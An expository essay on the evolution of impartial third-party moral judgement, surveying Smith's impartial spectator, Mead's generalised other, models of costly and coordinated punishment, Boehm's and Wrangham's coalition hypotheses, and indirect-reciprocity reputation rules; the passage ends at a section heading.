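# The evolutionary origin of impartial third-party moral judgement, and whether it can ground norms for artificial agents

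## What third-party judgement, impartiality and the generalised other are

People make third-party moral judgements when they judge an act to be right or wrong even though it does not affect their own interests. They often do this when they gossip about their neighbours' quarrels or follow the trials of strangers, and they occasionally intervene. Many also believe that these judgements should be impartial, meaning that they should not depend on who acted or who was harmed. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how these habits evolved and whether their origin adds to or reduces the authority of impartial norms.

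Suppose a tourist at a market stall pays with a twenty, and the stallholder gives her change for a ten. A man waiting behind her, who knows neither of them, notices and objects. He has judged, as a third party, that the stallholder did wrong. If he then warns other customers off the stall, he also costs the stallholder business, and that is third-party punishment. We can't tell from this scene whether he is impartial. We would need to know whether he would still object if the stallholder were his brother.

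A person can judge without punishing, and can do either without being impartial. Many people disapprove of an act and keep quiet. *Mysteries of morality*, by the psychologists DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), points out that the crowds at public executions wanted offenders to suffer, but that this does not show that anyone in the crowd would have inflicted the penalty at a loss to themselves. Someone may also be eager to punish cheats but spare relatives who cheat. DeScioli and Kurzban therefore treat judgement, punishment and impartiality as separate mysteries, represented respectively by the scale, sword and blindfold of Lady Justice. They argue that most evolutionary writing on morality explains why people help one another but leaves all three unexplained.

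### Actor, second party, third party

The stallholder is the actor, the tourist is the second party, and the man in the queue is the third party. These are positions, and the same person can occupy different ones at different times. DeScioli and Kurzban compare them to serving and receiving in tennis, which set the same player different problems. An actor decides beforehand, knows his own intentions, and has reason to hide them if they are bad. A third party mostly judges afterwards and has to guess whether the actor cheated or miscounted. He must also consider whether anyone will believe his accusation and whether the accused will retaliate. The second party wants to avoid the loss or, failing that, to get help, and he gets more help by saying "he cheated me" than "I am ten short".

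Three-party interactions of this kind also occur without morality. When moth larvae attack maize, the plant releases a chemical that attracts parasitic wasps, which inject their eggs into the larvae. Maize evolved a way to send the signal and wasps evolved a way to detect it, because a victim and a third party need different abilities. DeScioli and Kurzban similarly infer that the mental mechanisms that govern people's own conduct, which they call conscience, are probably distinct from those for judging others, which they call condemnation. An explanation of conscience will therefore not automatically explain condemnation.

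This is an argument from design and proves little by itself, though it fits some experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants had to assign themselves and another person to two tasks, one more desirable than the other, and could flip a coin to decide. Nearly all said afterwards that flipping the coin was the right thing to do, but only about half had flipped it. Both among those who flipped and among those who didn't, 90% gave themselves the better task. People can evidently hold a standard without following it, although ordinary temptation would produce the same gap without any separate mechanism.

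Third parties are often present when real wrongdoing occurs. In American crime statistics for 1993–1999, bystanders were present at 72% of assaults, and roughly half of them got involved. Pure third parties, who have no stake in the matter, are rarer. Even a man who shops at a market every week has some stake in its sellers being honest. The definition describes one end of a scale, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence is deciding how close a given bystander is to that end.

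### Four accounts of the fair observer

Philosophers asked how partial people can judge fairly long before anyone asked how natural selection could have produced that ability. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that people evaluate character through sympathy, which is stronger towards those near to them. If everyone judged from their own position, they would often disagree about the same person. Hume's answer was that people learn to judge from a "common point of view", which anyone can adopt regardless of their own position and which provides a steady standard of approval and blame. Their feelings may remain as partial as before, but they correct the judgements they express to one another.

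Hume's friend Adam Smith gave a more complex account of the process in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, revised until 1790). The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe describes how it begins in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. An observer imagines being in the actor's situation and feels something as a result. The observer approves if that feeling agrees with what the actor feels, and disapproves if it doesn't. At this stage, the judgement is only a psychological reaction, with all the observer's biases.

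The correction comes from living among other observers. Smith thought that somebody who grew up alone could not think about the beauty or deformity of his own mind, just as he could not think about that of his own face, because he would have no mirror. Other people's reactions provide one. A person learns to look at his own conduct through their eyes, dividing himself into a judge and the person being judged. But real observers are often ill-informed or have something at stake, and people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. So they imagine an observer who knows the facts and has no stake in them, whom Smith called the impartial spectator.

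Smith explained the spectator's role by describing the view from his window. The distant mountains seemed smaller than the room he was writing in, and he could compare their sizes properly only by imagining himself about equally far from both. A person's own interests seem too large to him in the same way. To weigh them against a stranger's, he has to view both "with the eyes of a third person", rather than from his own position or the stranger's. Smith also imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, though the prospect of losing his little finger tomorrow would keep him awake all night. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million lives to save the finger. Smith argued that benevolence is much too feeble to explain this, and that the judge within stops him by reminding him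 that he is only "one of the multitude" and no better than anybody else.

That judge never becomes quite independent of the society that trained it. Smith conceded that when every real observer condemns a man, the imagined one acquits him only "with fear and hesitation". (Twentieth-century ideal observer theory made the spectator all-knowing, which removes this weakness and most of the psychology with it.)

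Edward Westermarck (1862–1939), a Finnish sociologist and philosopher who spent more than six years on fieldwork in Morocco, took from Smith the question of what uninvolved bystanders actually feel, which he could study empirically. He held that moral disapproval is a kind of resentment, closely related to anger and the wish for revenge, and that the main thing that makes resentment moral is disinterestedness. A person's indignation is disinterested if it does not depend on any harm or benefit to himself. The man in the queue easily meets this test, and the tourist also meets it if she would be just as indignant had the stallholder cheated somebody else.

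Pipatti (2023), in *Foreword to Edward Westermarck's Lectures on Adam Smith*, lists two further marks of moral emotions. One is a "flavor of generality", the assumption that most people in one's group would react alike. The other is impartiality, which Westermarck deliberately called *apparent* because the judge must feel that he favours neither side but need not be right about that. A man who condemns the killing of a fellow tribesman and applauds the killing of an outsider is swayed by his own membership, yet Westermarck still counted his blame and praise as moral emotions. He traced the feeling of impartiality to custom. A custom binds every member of a society alike, so a breach is equally wrong whoever commits it and whether or not it affects the person judging. The custom itself may still be grossly unfair to women or slaves. This is a low standard for impartiality, but it describes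 how many people actually make moral judgements.

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead (1863–1931) offered an account of how a person takes on the group's view. It appears in *Mind, Self, and Society*, a posthumous book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*, the book consists of student notes and selections from unpublished manuscripts, so its exact wording should be treated with caution. Mead contrasted play with the organised game. A child at play may be a parent and then a teacher, and nothing in the first role governs the next. To throw the ball sensibly in baseball, a child must already have in mind what the catcher and all the other players are about to do, and how their actions relate to the purpose of the game. The attitudes of the other players combine into an organised whole that guides each player's own move.

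Mead called this organised whole the generalised other. For a ball player it is the team, and for a member of a society it is the attitude of the whole community, which the person takes towards their own conduct. In one of his examples, the claim "This is my property" is effective because the speaker and the hearers share a set of responses to such claims, including respect for other people's property. A dog will fight for its bone, but Mead thought it did not take the attitude of the dog that wants to steal it.

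Mead's generalised other differs from Smith's spectator, and the two can lead to different judgements. Smith's spectator has no particular connection with either party, whereas the generalised other is made up of people who do have such connections, and it is only as fair as they are. Mead himself says that a loyal member of a political party adopts the party's attitude towards everyone outside it. Similarly, if stallholders all thought it fine to cheat tourists, their generalised other would permit the short change. Mead did allow for wider groups, such as all debtors or all creditors, and the widest includes everyone who can take part in communication. Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account also moves from particular partners to a whole group, from a "we" of two to a "we" of an entire culture.

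### Three senses of impartiality

On a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, which DeScioli and Kurzban quote, a person A is impartial in respect R with regard to a group G if and only if A's actions in respect R do not depend on which members of G they benefit or harm. "Impartial" therefore covers several different achievements, and the word means little until someone specifies R and G. An impartial judge can also be wrong, or even inconsistent. A baseball umpire with an eccentrically narrow strike zone is impartial between the teams as long as both get the same zone, and so is an umpire who changes the zone at random.

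*Identity-blind impartiality* means judging an act by the same rule whoever the parties are, friends and kin included. The man in the queue is impartial in this sense if he would object to his brother as readily as to a stranger. The term describes how a judge applies a rule, whatever the rule is.

An *agent-neutral standard* applies to anyone who might perform a given act or fill a given role. Examples are "whoever keeps a stall gives the right change" and what a baseball team expects of its catcher, whichever child is catching. The neutrality lies in the standard rather than in how people apply it, so a village can have such a standard while half its inhabitants quietly excuse their relatives. The standard can also be narrow in whom it protects. "Whoever keeps a stall gives villagers the right change" applies to every stallholder, and a scrupulous bystander might apply it to brother and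 enemy alike, but a short-changed tourist would have no complaint under it.

She needs *equal consideration*, which gives the same weight to everyone's like interests, inside the group or outside it. It is unclear whether Smith's spectator meets this standard. He thought that the right degree of politeness or thrift varies from country to country, which suggests a separate spectator for each society, but in an earlier edition he called the spectator "the representative of mankind". Ben-Moshe proposes that the spectator develops in two stages. A societal spectator forms first, when people correct their misinformation and rein in their self-interest but keep their society's prejudices. Among slaveholders, "all concerned" may then mean all the slaveholders concerned. A universal spectator forms once the phrase includes everyone the act affects. This is an attractive repair to Smith's account,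 but people may not reach the second stage unaided, because they learned to see themselves through the eyes of their own society.

Smith also did not think we have a general duty to care equally about everyone. He thought it pointless to be anxious about people we can neither help nor hurt, and asked why anyone should trouble about "the world in the moon". His spectator also forbids a poor man to steal from a rich one even when the thief would gain far more than the victim would lose. Simply adding up equally weighted interests would not rule out such a theft. So a theory might explain very well why villagers hold one another to common rules without explaining why the tourist should count.

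### What selection favoured and how the mind does it

The question "Why did the man object?" has two kinds of answer. A psychological answer describes what went on in his mind, such as putting himself in the tourist's place, getting angry or recalling a rule. An evolutionary answer describes how such objections affected, over many generations, the survival and reproduction of people disposed to make them, or of their relatives or groups. Biologists call the first kind of answer proximate and the second ultimate. Pipatti notes that Westermarck pursued both, as questions of "how" and "why".

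Incest avoidance shows how the answers fit together. The mechanism is that growing up in the same household produces sexual aversion. Selection probably favoured this aversion because inbreeding harms offspring, though people can feel it without knowing anything about inbreeding. But DeScioli and Kurzban observe that these answers explain only why people avoid incest themselves, not why they want others to suffer for committing it. In principle, someone might even gain by encouraging competitors to commit incest, because it would harm the competitors' prospects.

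The motive behind condemnation can also differ from its function. The man in the queue may feel only disinterested anger, as Westermarck described it, even if the capacity for such anger spread because it benefited those who had it. That would not make him a hypocrite. The capacity may also have no function of its own. Several researchers regard condemnation as a by-product of conscience or disgust. DeScioli and Kurzban doubt this. They argue that a mind that confused its own conduct with other people's would be remarkably badly designed, and that aversion to an act does not amount to a wish for punishment.

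Hume, Smith and Mead mostly described how moral judgement works. When Smith did discuss why it exists, he credited Nature, who, when she "formed man for society", gave him a desire to please his fellows and a further desire to be what they ought to approve of. In 1871, Charles Darwin explained morality by natural selection instead, and proposed that groups with morality had out-competed groups without it. Westermarck used selection to explain resentment, which helps an animal to remove the cause of its pain. He used sympathy and custom to explain the impartial part of moral feeling, which is the part that is hardest to explain by selection.

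### The cost of stepping in

Objecting to other people's wrongs can be dangerous. DeScioli and Kurzban cite a study of people who confronted drivers for parking illegally in disabled spaces, in which three men assaulted one of the objectors. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft documented 82 executions of alleged sorcerers among the Gebusi of New Guinea, and the victims' kin killed 5% of the executioners in revenge. Milder interventions still take time and use up goodwill. If someone else would object anyway, a person who keeps quiet gets the benefits of enforcement, such as an honest market, without the risk or effort. This is the root of what theorists call the second-order free-rider problem.

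Impartiality brings a further disadvantage to the person who judges. The standard explanations of altruism all rely on favouritism towards kin, partners who return favours, or one's group. An ally who applies the rules evenly is less valuable than a loyal one, above all when an accusation is false and the evidence unclear, because the loyal friend will give the benefit of the doubt. DeScioli and Kurzban quote a Brazilian maxim, "For friends, everything; for enemies, the law". William Bulger, an American politician, acted on a similar principle when he refused to help the authorities find his brother, whom they wanted for 19 murders. David Kaczynski, by contrast, turned in his brother Theodore, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people. In a survey of American soldiers, 55% said that they would report a member of their own unit for needless violence against foreign civilians, though this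 is easier to say than to do. Without assuming that people are usually impartial, DeScioli and Kurzban ask why they ever are, and why they praise impartiality and claim to practise it even when they do not.

If the stallholder is his brother and the man in the queue speaks up, the tourist gets her ten back and flies home, but the man has fallen out with someone whose help he may need for the rest of his life. On the face of it, a disposition to speak up anyway should have died out long ago.

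## Punishment that benefits the group, and coalitions against bullies

The man in the queue would lose by speaking up, but everyone who shops at the market might gain, because stallholders cheat less when they expect bystanders to object. Some anthropologists and economists think the willingness to punish spread because such benefits helped groups with punishers out-compete groups without them. Darwin had made much the same argument about morality in general. But it is hard to explain how punishers lasted long enough within their own groups for those groups to benefit.

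### The second-order free-rider problem

In a simple example, ten people share an irrigation ditch, and each decides whether to help maintain it. A person who helps gives up 1 unit, and her work yields 3 units, which all ten share equally. She gets back 0.3 from her own work, so anyone who stays at home saves 0.7. If all ten help, each gains 2 overall, and if nobody helps, each gains nothing. Economists call this a public goods game, and they call a person who stays at home a defector.

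If one person defects, the nine contributions yield 27, or 2.7 for each of the ten. The contributors have each paid 1, so they net 1.7, while the defector keeps the full 2.7. Two contributors then each pay 0.5 to fine the defector 1. This leaves the defector with 0.7, each punisher with 1.2, and each of the other seven contributors with 1.7.

| | One defects, nobody punishes | One defects, two punish | All ten contribute |
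|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who does not punish | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Contributor who punishes | – | 1.2 | 2 |
| Defector | 2.7 | 0.7 | – |

The fines work, because the defector would have earned 2 by helping and will probably help next time. But people who contribute and leave the punishing to others do best, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. If they have more children, or if others copy their success, punishers become rarer each generation. Once the punishers are gone, defectors again do better than contributors, and the contributors disappear too.

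If the defector reforms, the tenth contribution adds 0.3 to everyone's share in each later round, so a punisher recovers her 0.5 after two rounds. The seven who did not punish receive the same 0.3 per round, but they gave up nothing to punish the defector.

### When defectors are rare

A punisher earns less than contributors who don't punish only when there is somebody to punish. If one person defects in every round, the punisher earns 0.5 less per round than they do. If someone defects in one round out of twenty, the average gap is 0.025, and if nobody ever defects, the gap disappears. A contributor's disadvantage against a defector does not shrink as defectors become rarer, because she still gives up 1 that the defector keeps.

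Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, built a model of group selection on the difference between contributors' and punishers' losses. Earlier models had suggested that people would go on making sacrifices for non-relatives only in small groups. In larger groups, contributors' steady losses wipe them out within each group faster than competition between groups can restore them. Punishers, however, lose very little in a group where almost everyone contributes. Even weak competition between groups, in which cooperative groups occasionally replace uncooperative ones that die out, can make up for these losses. Punishment then keeps defectors rare, so the punishers' losses stay small.

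The reasoning works only once punishers are common. A lone contributor who punishes nine defectors at the ditch loses 1 by contributing and 4.5 by fining them, gets 0.3 back, and finishes at −5.2, while each defector finishes at −0.7. No plausible competition between groups would make up for that difference.

The best-known version of the theory, cultural group selection, concerns customs more than genes. As Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, people copy behaviour that is common or successful around them and penalise those who depart from it. Groups therefore come to differ in their norms, and norms spread if they help a group compete. This can happen through war, but people may also imitate or join a prestigious neighbouring group, and some groups grow faster than others. Culture also changes much faster than genes.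 Migrants bring their genes into a group but can adopt its customs, so cultural differences between groups can survive a good deal of mixing.

Espín and colleagues also treat competition between groups as necessary for selecting rules that are good for the group, because punishment can maintain almost any rule. If everyone fines people who eat a certain fish, people have a reason to avoid it. Food taboos, dress codes and even harmful practices such as female genital cutting can persist in this way. The theory explains rules that help nobody as stable customs that competition has not yet removed. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to refute by pointing to any particular rule.

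### Punishing only in company

The lone punisher at the ditch acts rather unwisely when she fines nine people without first asking whether anyone would join her. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that people in small societies gossip before they punish, and usually hold back unless most of the group thinks the punishment is legitimate and it seems likely to work.

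In their main example, people interact in groups of 18. First, those willing to punish send a signal, which lowers their payoff enough that bluffing isn't worthwhile. Everybody then chooses whether to contribute. A punisher contributes, and joins in punishing those who don't, only if some minimum number of other members have also signalled. If too few have, she defects like the rest and loses only what she gave up to signal. The group interacts for about 25 rounds on average, and anyone who has been punished contributes from then on, apart from occasional lapses.

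Punishers also lose less when they act together, the idea being that a badly outnumbered target can hardly hit back. In the example, a lone punisher loses *k* by punishing a defector, while each of *n* punishers loses *k*/*n*². Two punishers therefore lose a quarter of *k* each, or half of *k* in total, and four lose a sixteenth of *k* each, or a quarter of *k* in total.

Suppose that each punisher acts only if at least three others have signalled, so that a group needs four. In a group with exactly four, none of them benefits from quitting, because the other three would stop punishing and the quitter would lose the benefits of cooperation too. In a group with five or more, a punisher could quit and still enjoy the cooperation that the others maintain. In a group with fewer than four, a punisher wastes the effort of signalling. Punishers therefore have the advantage only in groups with exactly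 four, and selection favours them as long as such groups are common enough. As punishers become more common, more groups have more than four and the advantage fades. The population settles at a mixture of people who punish and people who never do.

Second-order free-riders therefore survive in this model without taking over. Boyd and his co-authors tested this by adding people who never punish but who contribute from the start whenever enough others have signalled. They replaced the old non-punishers and left the share of punishers about the same.

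Punishers must also be able to spread when they are rare. If groups form at random, a rare punisher is usually the only one in her group, so she gains nothing by signalling that she is willing to punish. If group members are slightly related, at a level of 0.07 (a rough estimate for human foraging bands), punishers meet each other more often than they would by chance. Those who require no more than three companions can then spread from very small numbers if cooperation yields four times what a cooperator gives up, but not if it yields only twice as much. When the minimum is four punishers, groups obtain about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring.

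This improves on the 2003 model, but the result depends on the newer model's assumptions. If the total fitness punishers lose did not fall when they acted together, they would have to be far more common before selection favoured them. The result also depends on which strategies the model includes. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) allowed every strategy, including the seemingly perverse one of punishing people who contribute. Coordinated punishment still emerged, but opportunists and antisocial punishers limited its stability.

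Punishers may also be able to get started if people can leave the common project and do something on their own. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, discuss a model by Hauert and colleagues in which such loners can spread among defectors, and cooperators who punish can then spread among the loners. But the population in this model keeps cycling between cooperation, defection and opting out, which Boyd, Gintis and Bowles consider less realistic than their own result.

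### Do people punish for the group's benefit?

Some critics accept that punishment supports cooperation but deny that competition between groups was needed to produce it. In the ditch example, a punisher makes up her losses after two rounds, and would do so sooner if cooperation were worth more. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, shows that when people deal with one another repeatedly, a punisher can gain more from the extra cooperation than she lost by punishing. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without group selection.

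These arguments seem to fail for people who punish strangers they will never meet again, as many do in laboratory games. Defenders of an individual-level explanation reply that such punishment is an evolutionary mistake. They argue that human psychology evolved when nearly everyone a person met was a relative or someone they would see again, and that it misfires among strangers. The most developed version of this view is deterrence theory, according to which punishment discourages others from mistreating the punisher or people the punisher depends on. The man in the queue might be reacting to a sign of how the stallholder would treat him or his family in future.

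Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, compared two families of theories about punishment, using situations where their predictions differ. According to the first, people punish to maintain cooperative group norms. According to the second, they punish to get more out of their own exchanges. In every such situation, participants behaved as the second family predicted.

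An experiment in five towns in southern Spain led Espín and colleagues to the opposite conclusion. The 320 participants were either *Gitanos* (Spanish Roma) or members of the non-Roma majority. In anonymous groups of four, each person received €10 and could put some of it into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Afterwards, each could spend €1 to take €3 from another member. *Gitanos* did not punish *Gitano* free-riders in all-*Gitano* groups. In groups with two members from each community, both *Gitanos* and majority participants punished *Gitano* free-riders harshly. Espín and colleagues suggest that *Gitanos* were protecting their people's reputation and identity in front of outsiders, while majority participants were enforcing a norm that everyone should cooperate. They argue that deterrence theory cannot explain this pattern.

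The experiment is good evidence that people punish according to what their culture expects. It is weaker evidence about how those expectations evolved, because a psychology that evolved for personal advantage might also learn local norms. Rebers and Koopmans (2012) tested the role of group competition more directly in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*. They reasoned that if group competition had shaped punishment, people should punish defectors more readily when their group is competing against another, but punish cooperators no more than usual. Both predictions held. However, the increase came entirely from people making their punishment more conditional when groups competed, so the result does not show a general rise in willingness to punish.

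Another objection is that punishment can do groups more harm than good. In many experiments, the fines and the costs of imposing them exceed the gains from extra cooperation, and some participants punish the people who contributed most. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles blame the design of these experiments, which usually prevents punishers from consulting one another. When participants can communicate or coordinate, punishment often raises the group's average earnings. Sceptics have also doubted that people make sacrifices to punish others outside the laboratory. Bowles, Boyd and colleagues, in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, respond with reports from small societies without courts or police, where disciplining defectors is essential to cooperation and often requires some sacrifice from the punisher.

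The claim that punishment can maintain any rule at all is also open to question. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had participants play a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In some conditions most partners cooperated, and in others most defected. If people simply enforced whatever the majority did, they should have punished cooperators when defection was the norm. Participants punished cooperators in that case much less often than they punished defectors when cooperation was the norm. They may have brought a cooperative norm with them from outside, as a supporter of cultural group selection would expect, but the result suggests that harmful or useless rules are harder to maintain than the simplest models imply.

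None of these models contains a third party in the strict sense. In the ditch example, for instance, each punisher lost 0.3 because of the defector. The explanation extends to the short-changed tourist only if the man in the queue is protecting a practice of honest dealing that also benefits him. That is plausible in a market he uses every week, but less plausible when he reads about a trial in a foreign newspaper.

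The models also assume impartiality instead of explaining it. In the 2010 model, punishers fine anyone who defects, provided there are enough punishers in the group. Suppose we add a man who fines every defector except his brother. Whenever his brother defects, he avoids the loss he would take by punishing and spares a close relative the fine, so he does better than an even-handed punisher in the same group. A group of even-handed punishers might still out-compete a group of men like him, and even-handedness would add little to each punisher's losses as long as brothers seldom defected. Group selection could therefore in principle explain why people condemn their allies, just as it explains why they punish at all. But this needs a further model, especially for small bands where almost everyone has a relative.

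A more serious gap in this explanation is the treatment of outsiders. A rule can benefit a group without protecting anyone else. A market town, for example, may profit from cheating tourists. Competition between groups could produce a standard that binds every member equally, but it gives members little reason to consider outsiders equally and sometimes a reason to harm them.

### Followers who dominate their leaders

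A different approach starts with bullies instead of free-riders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm wondered why many small societies lack strong leaders. Chimpanzees, gorillas, and human chiefdoms, kingdoms and states all have dominance hierarchies, which makes egalitarian bands look like an anomaly. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) argued that the members of egalitarian societies deliberately keep them equal. Many of his colleagues attributed equality to circumstances such as a particular environment or way of life, but Boehm objected that egalitarian societies occur in a wide variety of circumstances.

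Boehm called the arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. People in these societies still want to dominate, but each would rather live among equals than submit to someone else, so the weaker members combine to control the stronger. They share an ethos that disapproves of bossiness, especially in leaders. Boehm surveyed 48 societies, from small foraging bands to more settled chiefdoms, and found that people restrained anyone who tried to dominate through public opinion, criticism, ridicule and disobedience, and in extreme cases through harsher sanctions. This control is usually so routine that a visiting anthropologist may hardly notice it.

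This solves part of the second-order problem, because a bully threatens all his subordinates and each of them gains when he is gone. Each also loses little by confronting him if they act together, as in the model from the 2010 paper, which cites Boehm's work. A subordinate might still prefer to let the others confront him, but if the bully defeats the few who resist, he will remain a danger to those who did not join in.

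### Killing by agreement

Boehm later proposed that these coalitions had changed human nature. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has developed this idea, which he calls the execution hypothesis in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021). It holds that at some point in the Middle Pleistocene, alliances of bullied males began killing the most aggressive male in their group. Since men who could safely kill him could kill anyone, a reputation as a troublemaker, a miser or a bringer of bad luck could now get a person killed, and people who cared about the group's opinion and kept its rules were more likely to survive. Wrangham compares cooperative behaviour to a tax that people impose on themselves to avoid punishment. He suggests that over at least 12,000 generations, this selection made people less aggressive, more conformist and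 more punitive towards those who did not conform, since anyone who seemed to side with an offender might be killed next.

Domesticated mammals tend to have shorter faces, smaller teeth and lighter bodies than their wild relatives, and their males and females differ less from each other. Fossils of *Homo sapiens* show similar trends beginning about 315,000 years ago, but Neanderthal fossils do not. Wrangham infers, partly from this anatomical evidence, that our species domesticated itself, meaning that it lost much of its *reactive* aggression, the hot-tempered response to provocation. Genetic work supports the comparison. In humans, reduced activity of the gene BAZ1B slows the formation and migration of certain embryonic cells. Many researchers suspect that a similar slowdown contributes to the typical appearance and tameness of domesticated animals.

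This evidence suggests that selection favoured calmer people, but it isn't evidence of executions. Even the direct evidence on violence is unclear, since a comparison of skulls found injuries in about 5% of both Neanderthals and early modern humans. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020) quotes Wrangham's admission that nobody can calculate how often people executed one another in the Pleistocene. The ethnographic record shows at least that such killings happen. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports 22 homicides committed by !Kung foragers in southern Africa before outside authorities took over, including four that an earlier study had interpreted as killings of violent people with the community's approval.

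Boehm thought that chimpanzees also gang up on bullies, which raises the question of why they have remained so domineering. Wrangham re-examined the 13 severe gang attacks on adult males that Boehm had collected, seven of them fatal. The alpha male was an attacker in six cases and a victim in only three, and the male who led the gang always kept or gained the top rank. The attacks also showed little sign of planning. For example, an alpha named Pimu bit a rival who was grooming him, and the two fought. After the rival had gone, four other males arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu. He died, and the male who led the attack replaced him as alpha.

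Human killers, by contrast, can agree on a victim beforehand and ambush him. Wrangham argues that this requires language, because subordinates need to find out who will join them before the alpha does. He considers improved weapons a less likely cause, since people already had good spears 400,000 years ago and nothing much better appeared when self-domestication began. But his explanation requires our ancestors to have had more sophisticated language than the Neanderthals before becoming tamer themselves, and he concedes that nobody has explained why they would. Nobody has formally worked out, either, when subordinates gain by killing an alpha, who might be useful to them in a hunt or a fight.

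The same tameness has competing explanations. Women may have preferred gentler men, or larger brains may have brought better self-control. Del Savio and Mameli argue that people could have excluded bullies from food and company without killing them. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), Wrangham reviews nine proposals and requires each to explain both why very aggressive males left fewer descendants and why this happened only in *Homo sapiens*. He doubts that ostracism would stop a physically powerful man unless the group could ultimately kill him. His objection is sensible, but his own proposal meets the second requirement only if the story about language is right.

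### Who the coalition condemns

Boehm and Wrangham can explain why the rules apply even to the strong. The most formidable male in a chimpanzee group can do as he likes until a rival beats him, but even the strongest man in an egalitarian human band cannot, so a standard that once bound only the weak now binds everybody. Wrangham's hypothesis also gives an evolutionary reason for the habit Smith and Mead described of looking at one's own conduct through the eyes of the group, since a person who could anticipate the group's anger had a better chance of avoiding it.

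However, a coalition can be as partial as a bully. Its members have been his victims or expect to be, so they have a stake in the outcome, and their fear of him gives them no reason to protect an unpopular man who is convenient to blame. The Gebusi who executed alleged sorcerers also acted as a group. A coalition can impose useless rules as easily as useful ones, and once it is dangerous to stand out, people may enforce a food taboo just to show loyalty. But this explains why a rule persists better than it explains why anyone first cared what a neighbour ate.

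It is also unclear why the bully's friends should turn against him. Two males tried to defend Pimu, as one would expect allies to do. Yet according to Wrangham, the executioner in hunter-gatherer societies is typically a relative of the condemned man, chosen in advance by the others. A relative may be chosen because a killing within the family leaves fewer people with a motive for revenge, rather than because he impartially puts the group's judgement above his family. He may also have little choice once everyone else has agreed, because defending the condemned man could make him the next target. That explains why he goes along with the verdict, but not how people with different friends and relatives came to agree on it.

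## Reputation and the choice of partners

In the theories discussed so far, the man in the queue gained by objecting only if the market became more honest or the group got rid of a bully. Several other theories hold that people judge and punish on behalf of others because it improves their own standing. If the other customers see the man stand up for a stranger, one of them may later lend him money or go into business with him. If these theories are right, each judge benefits personally, and the second-order free-rider problem largely disappears.

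### Helping people with a good name

The biologist Richard Alexander argued in 1987 that morality grew largely out of what he called indirect reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, Ana helps Bruno and Bruno later helps Ana. In indirect reciprocity, Carla sees Ana help Bruno, or hears about it, and later helps Ana. Other people observe Carla in turn, and will help her if she treats deserving people well. Everyone therefore has a practical reason to notice how other people treat each other.

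Suppose these three belong to a large group of stallholders who mind one another's stalls. Each time, the helper loses 1 and the person helped gains 4. Every day each stallholder asks for help once and is asked once, and nearly all of them agree unless they know that the person asking is a shirker. A helper then nets 3 a day. A shirker loses nothing but gets help only from people who don't know her record. If half of them know it, she averages 2 a day and would do better to help. If only a tenth know it, she averages 3.6 and does better by shirking.

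The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out the general condition. If helping has a cost *c* and a benefit *b*, and *q* is the probability of knowing another person's reputation, then a helper gets *b* − *c* and a lone shirker gets *b*(1 − *q*). A helper therefore does better when *q* is greater than *c*/*b*, which for the stallholders is 1/4. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak 2006) treats indirect reciprocity as one of five mechanisms, including kin selection, by which natural selection can favour helping.

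The simple condition assumes that almost everybody already helps selectively and that nobody makes mistakes. It may also depend on sorting people into good and bad. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets both reputation and help vary by degree. In that model, incomplete information mainly affects how quickly opinions settle and does not change the overall conclusion.

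Judging others can benefit the judge in this kind of model. In the irrigation example, a punisher gave up 0.5 units of payoff to fine a defector, but a stallholder who turns away a shirker keeps 1 unit she would otherwise have lost. She holds on to that advantage only if other people understand why she refused.

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that Nowak and Sigmund's original rule, called image scoring, rates people by whether they helped, regardless of whom they helped or turned away. If Ana refuses to help a notorious shirker, she gets a bad reputation, and so does Bruno if he then refuses to help Ana. An honest mistake can start the same chain, for example if Ana means to mind a stall but falls ill. *A tale of two defectors* shows that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once people make errors, but a *standing* rule, which excuses justified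 refusals, can.

The following table shows four widely studied rules that an observer can use to assign a reputation to someone who has just helped or refused to help another person.

| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
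| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, known as the "leading eight". All eight let a person in good standing refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing her reputation. Two of them, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, differ in how they treat someone who helps everybody. She keeps her good standing under Simple Standing and can leave the judging to others, but under Stern Judging she loses it by helping someone in bad standing, so each person has a reason to find out who is in bad standing. This is probably the best argument that third-party judgement benefits the judge. It also resembles Wrangham's suggestion that siding with an offender became dangerous, except that here people withhold help instead of killing anyone.

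### When observers disagree

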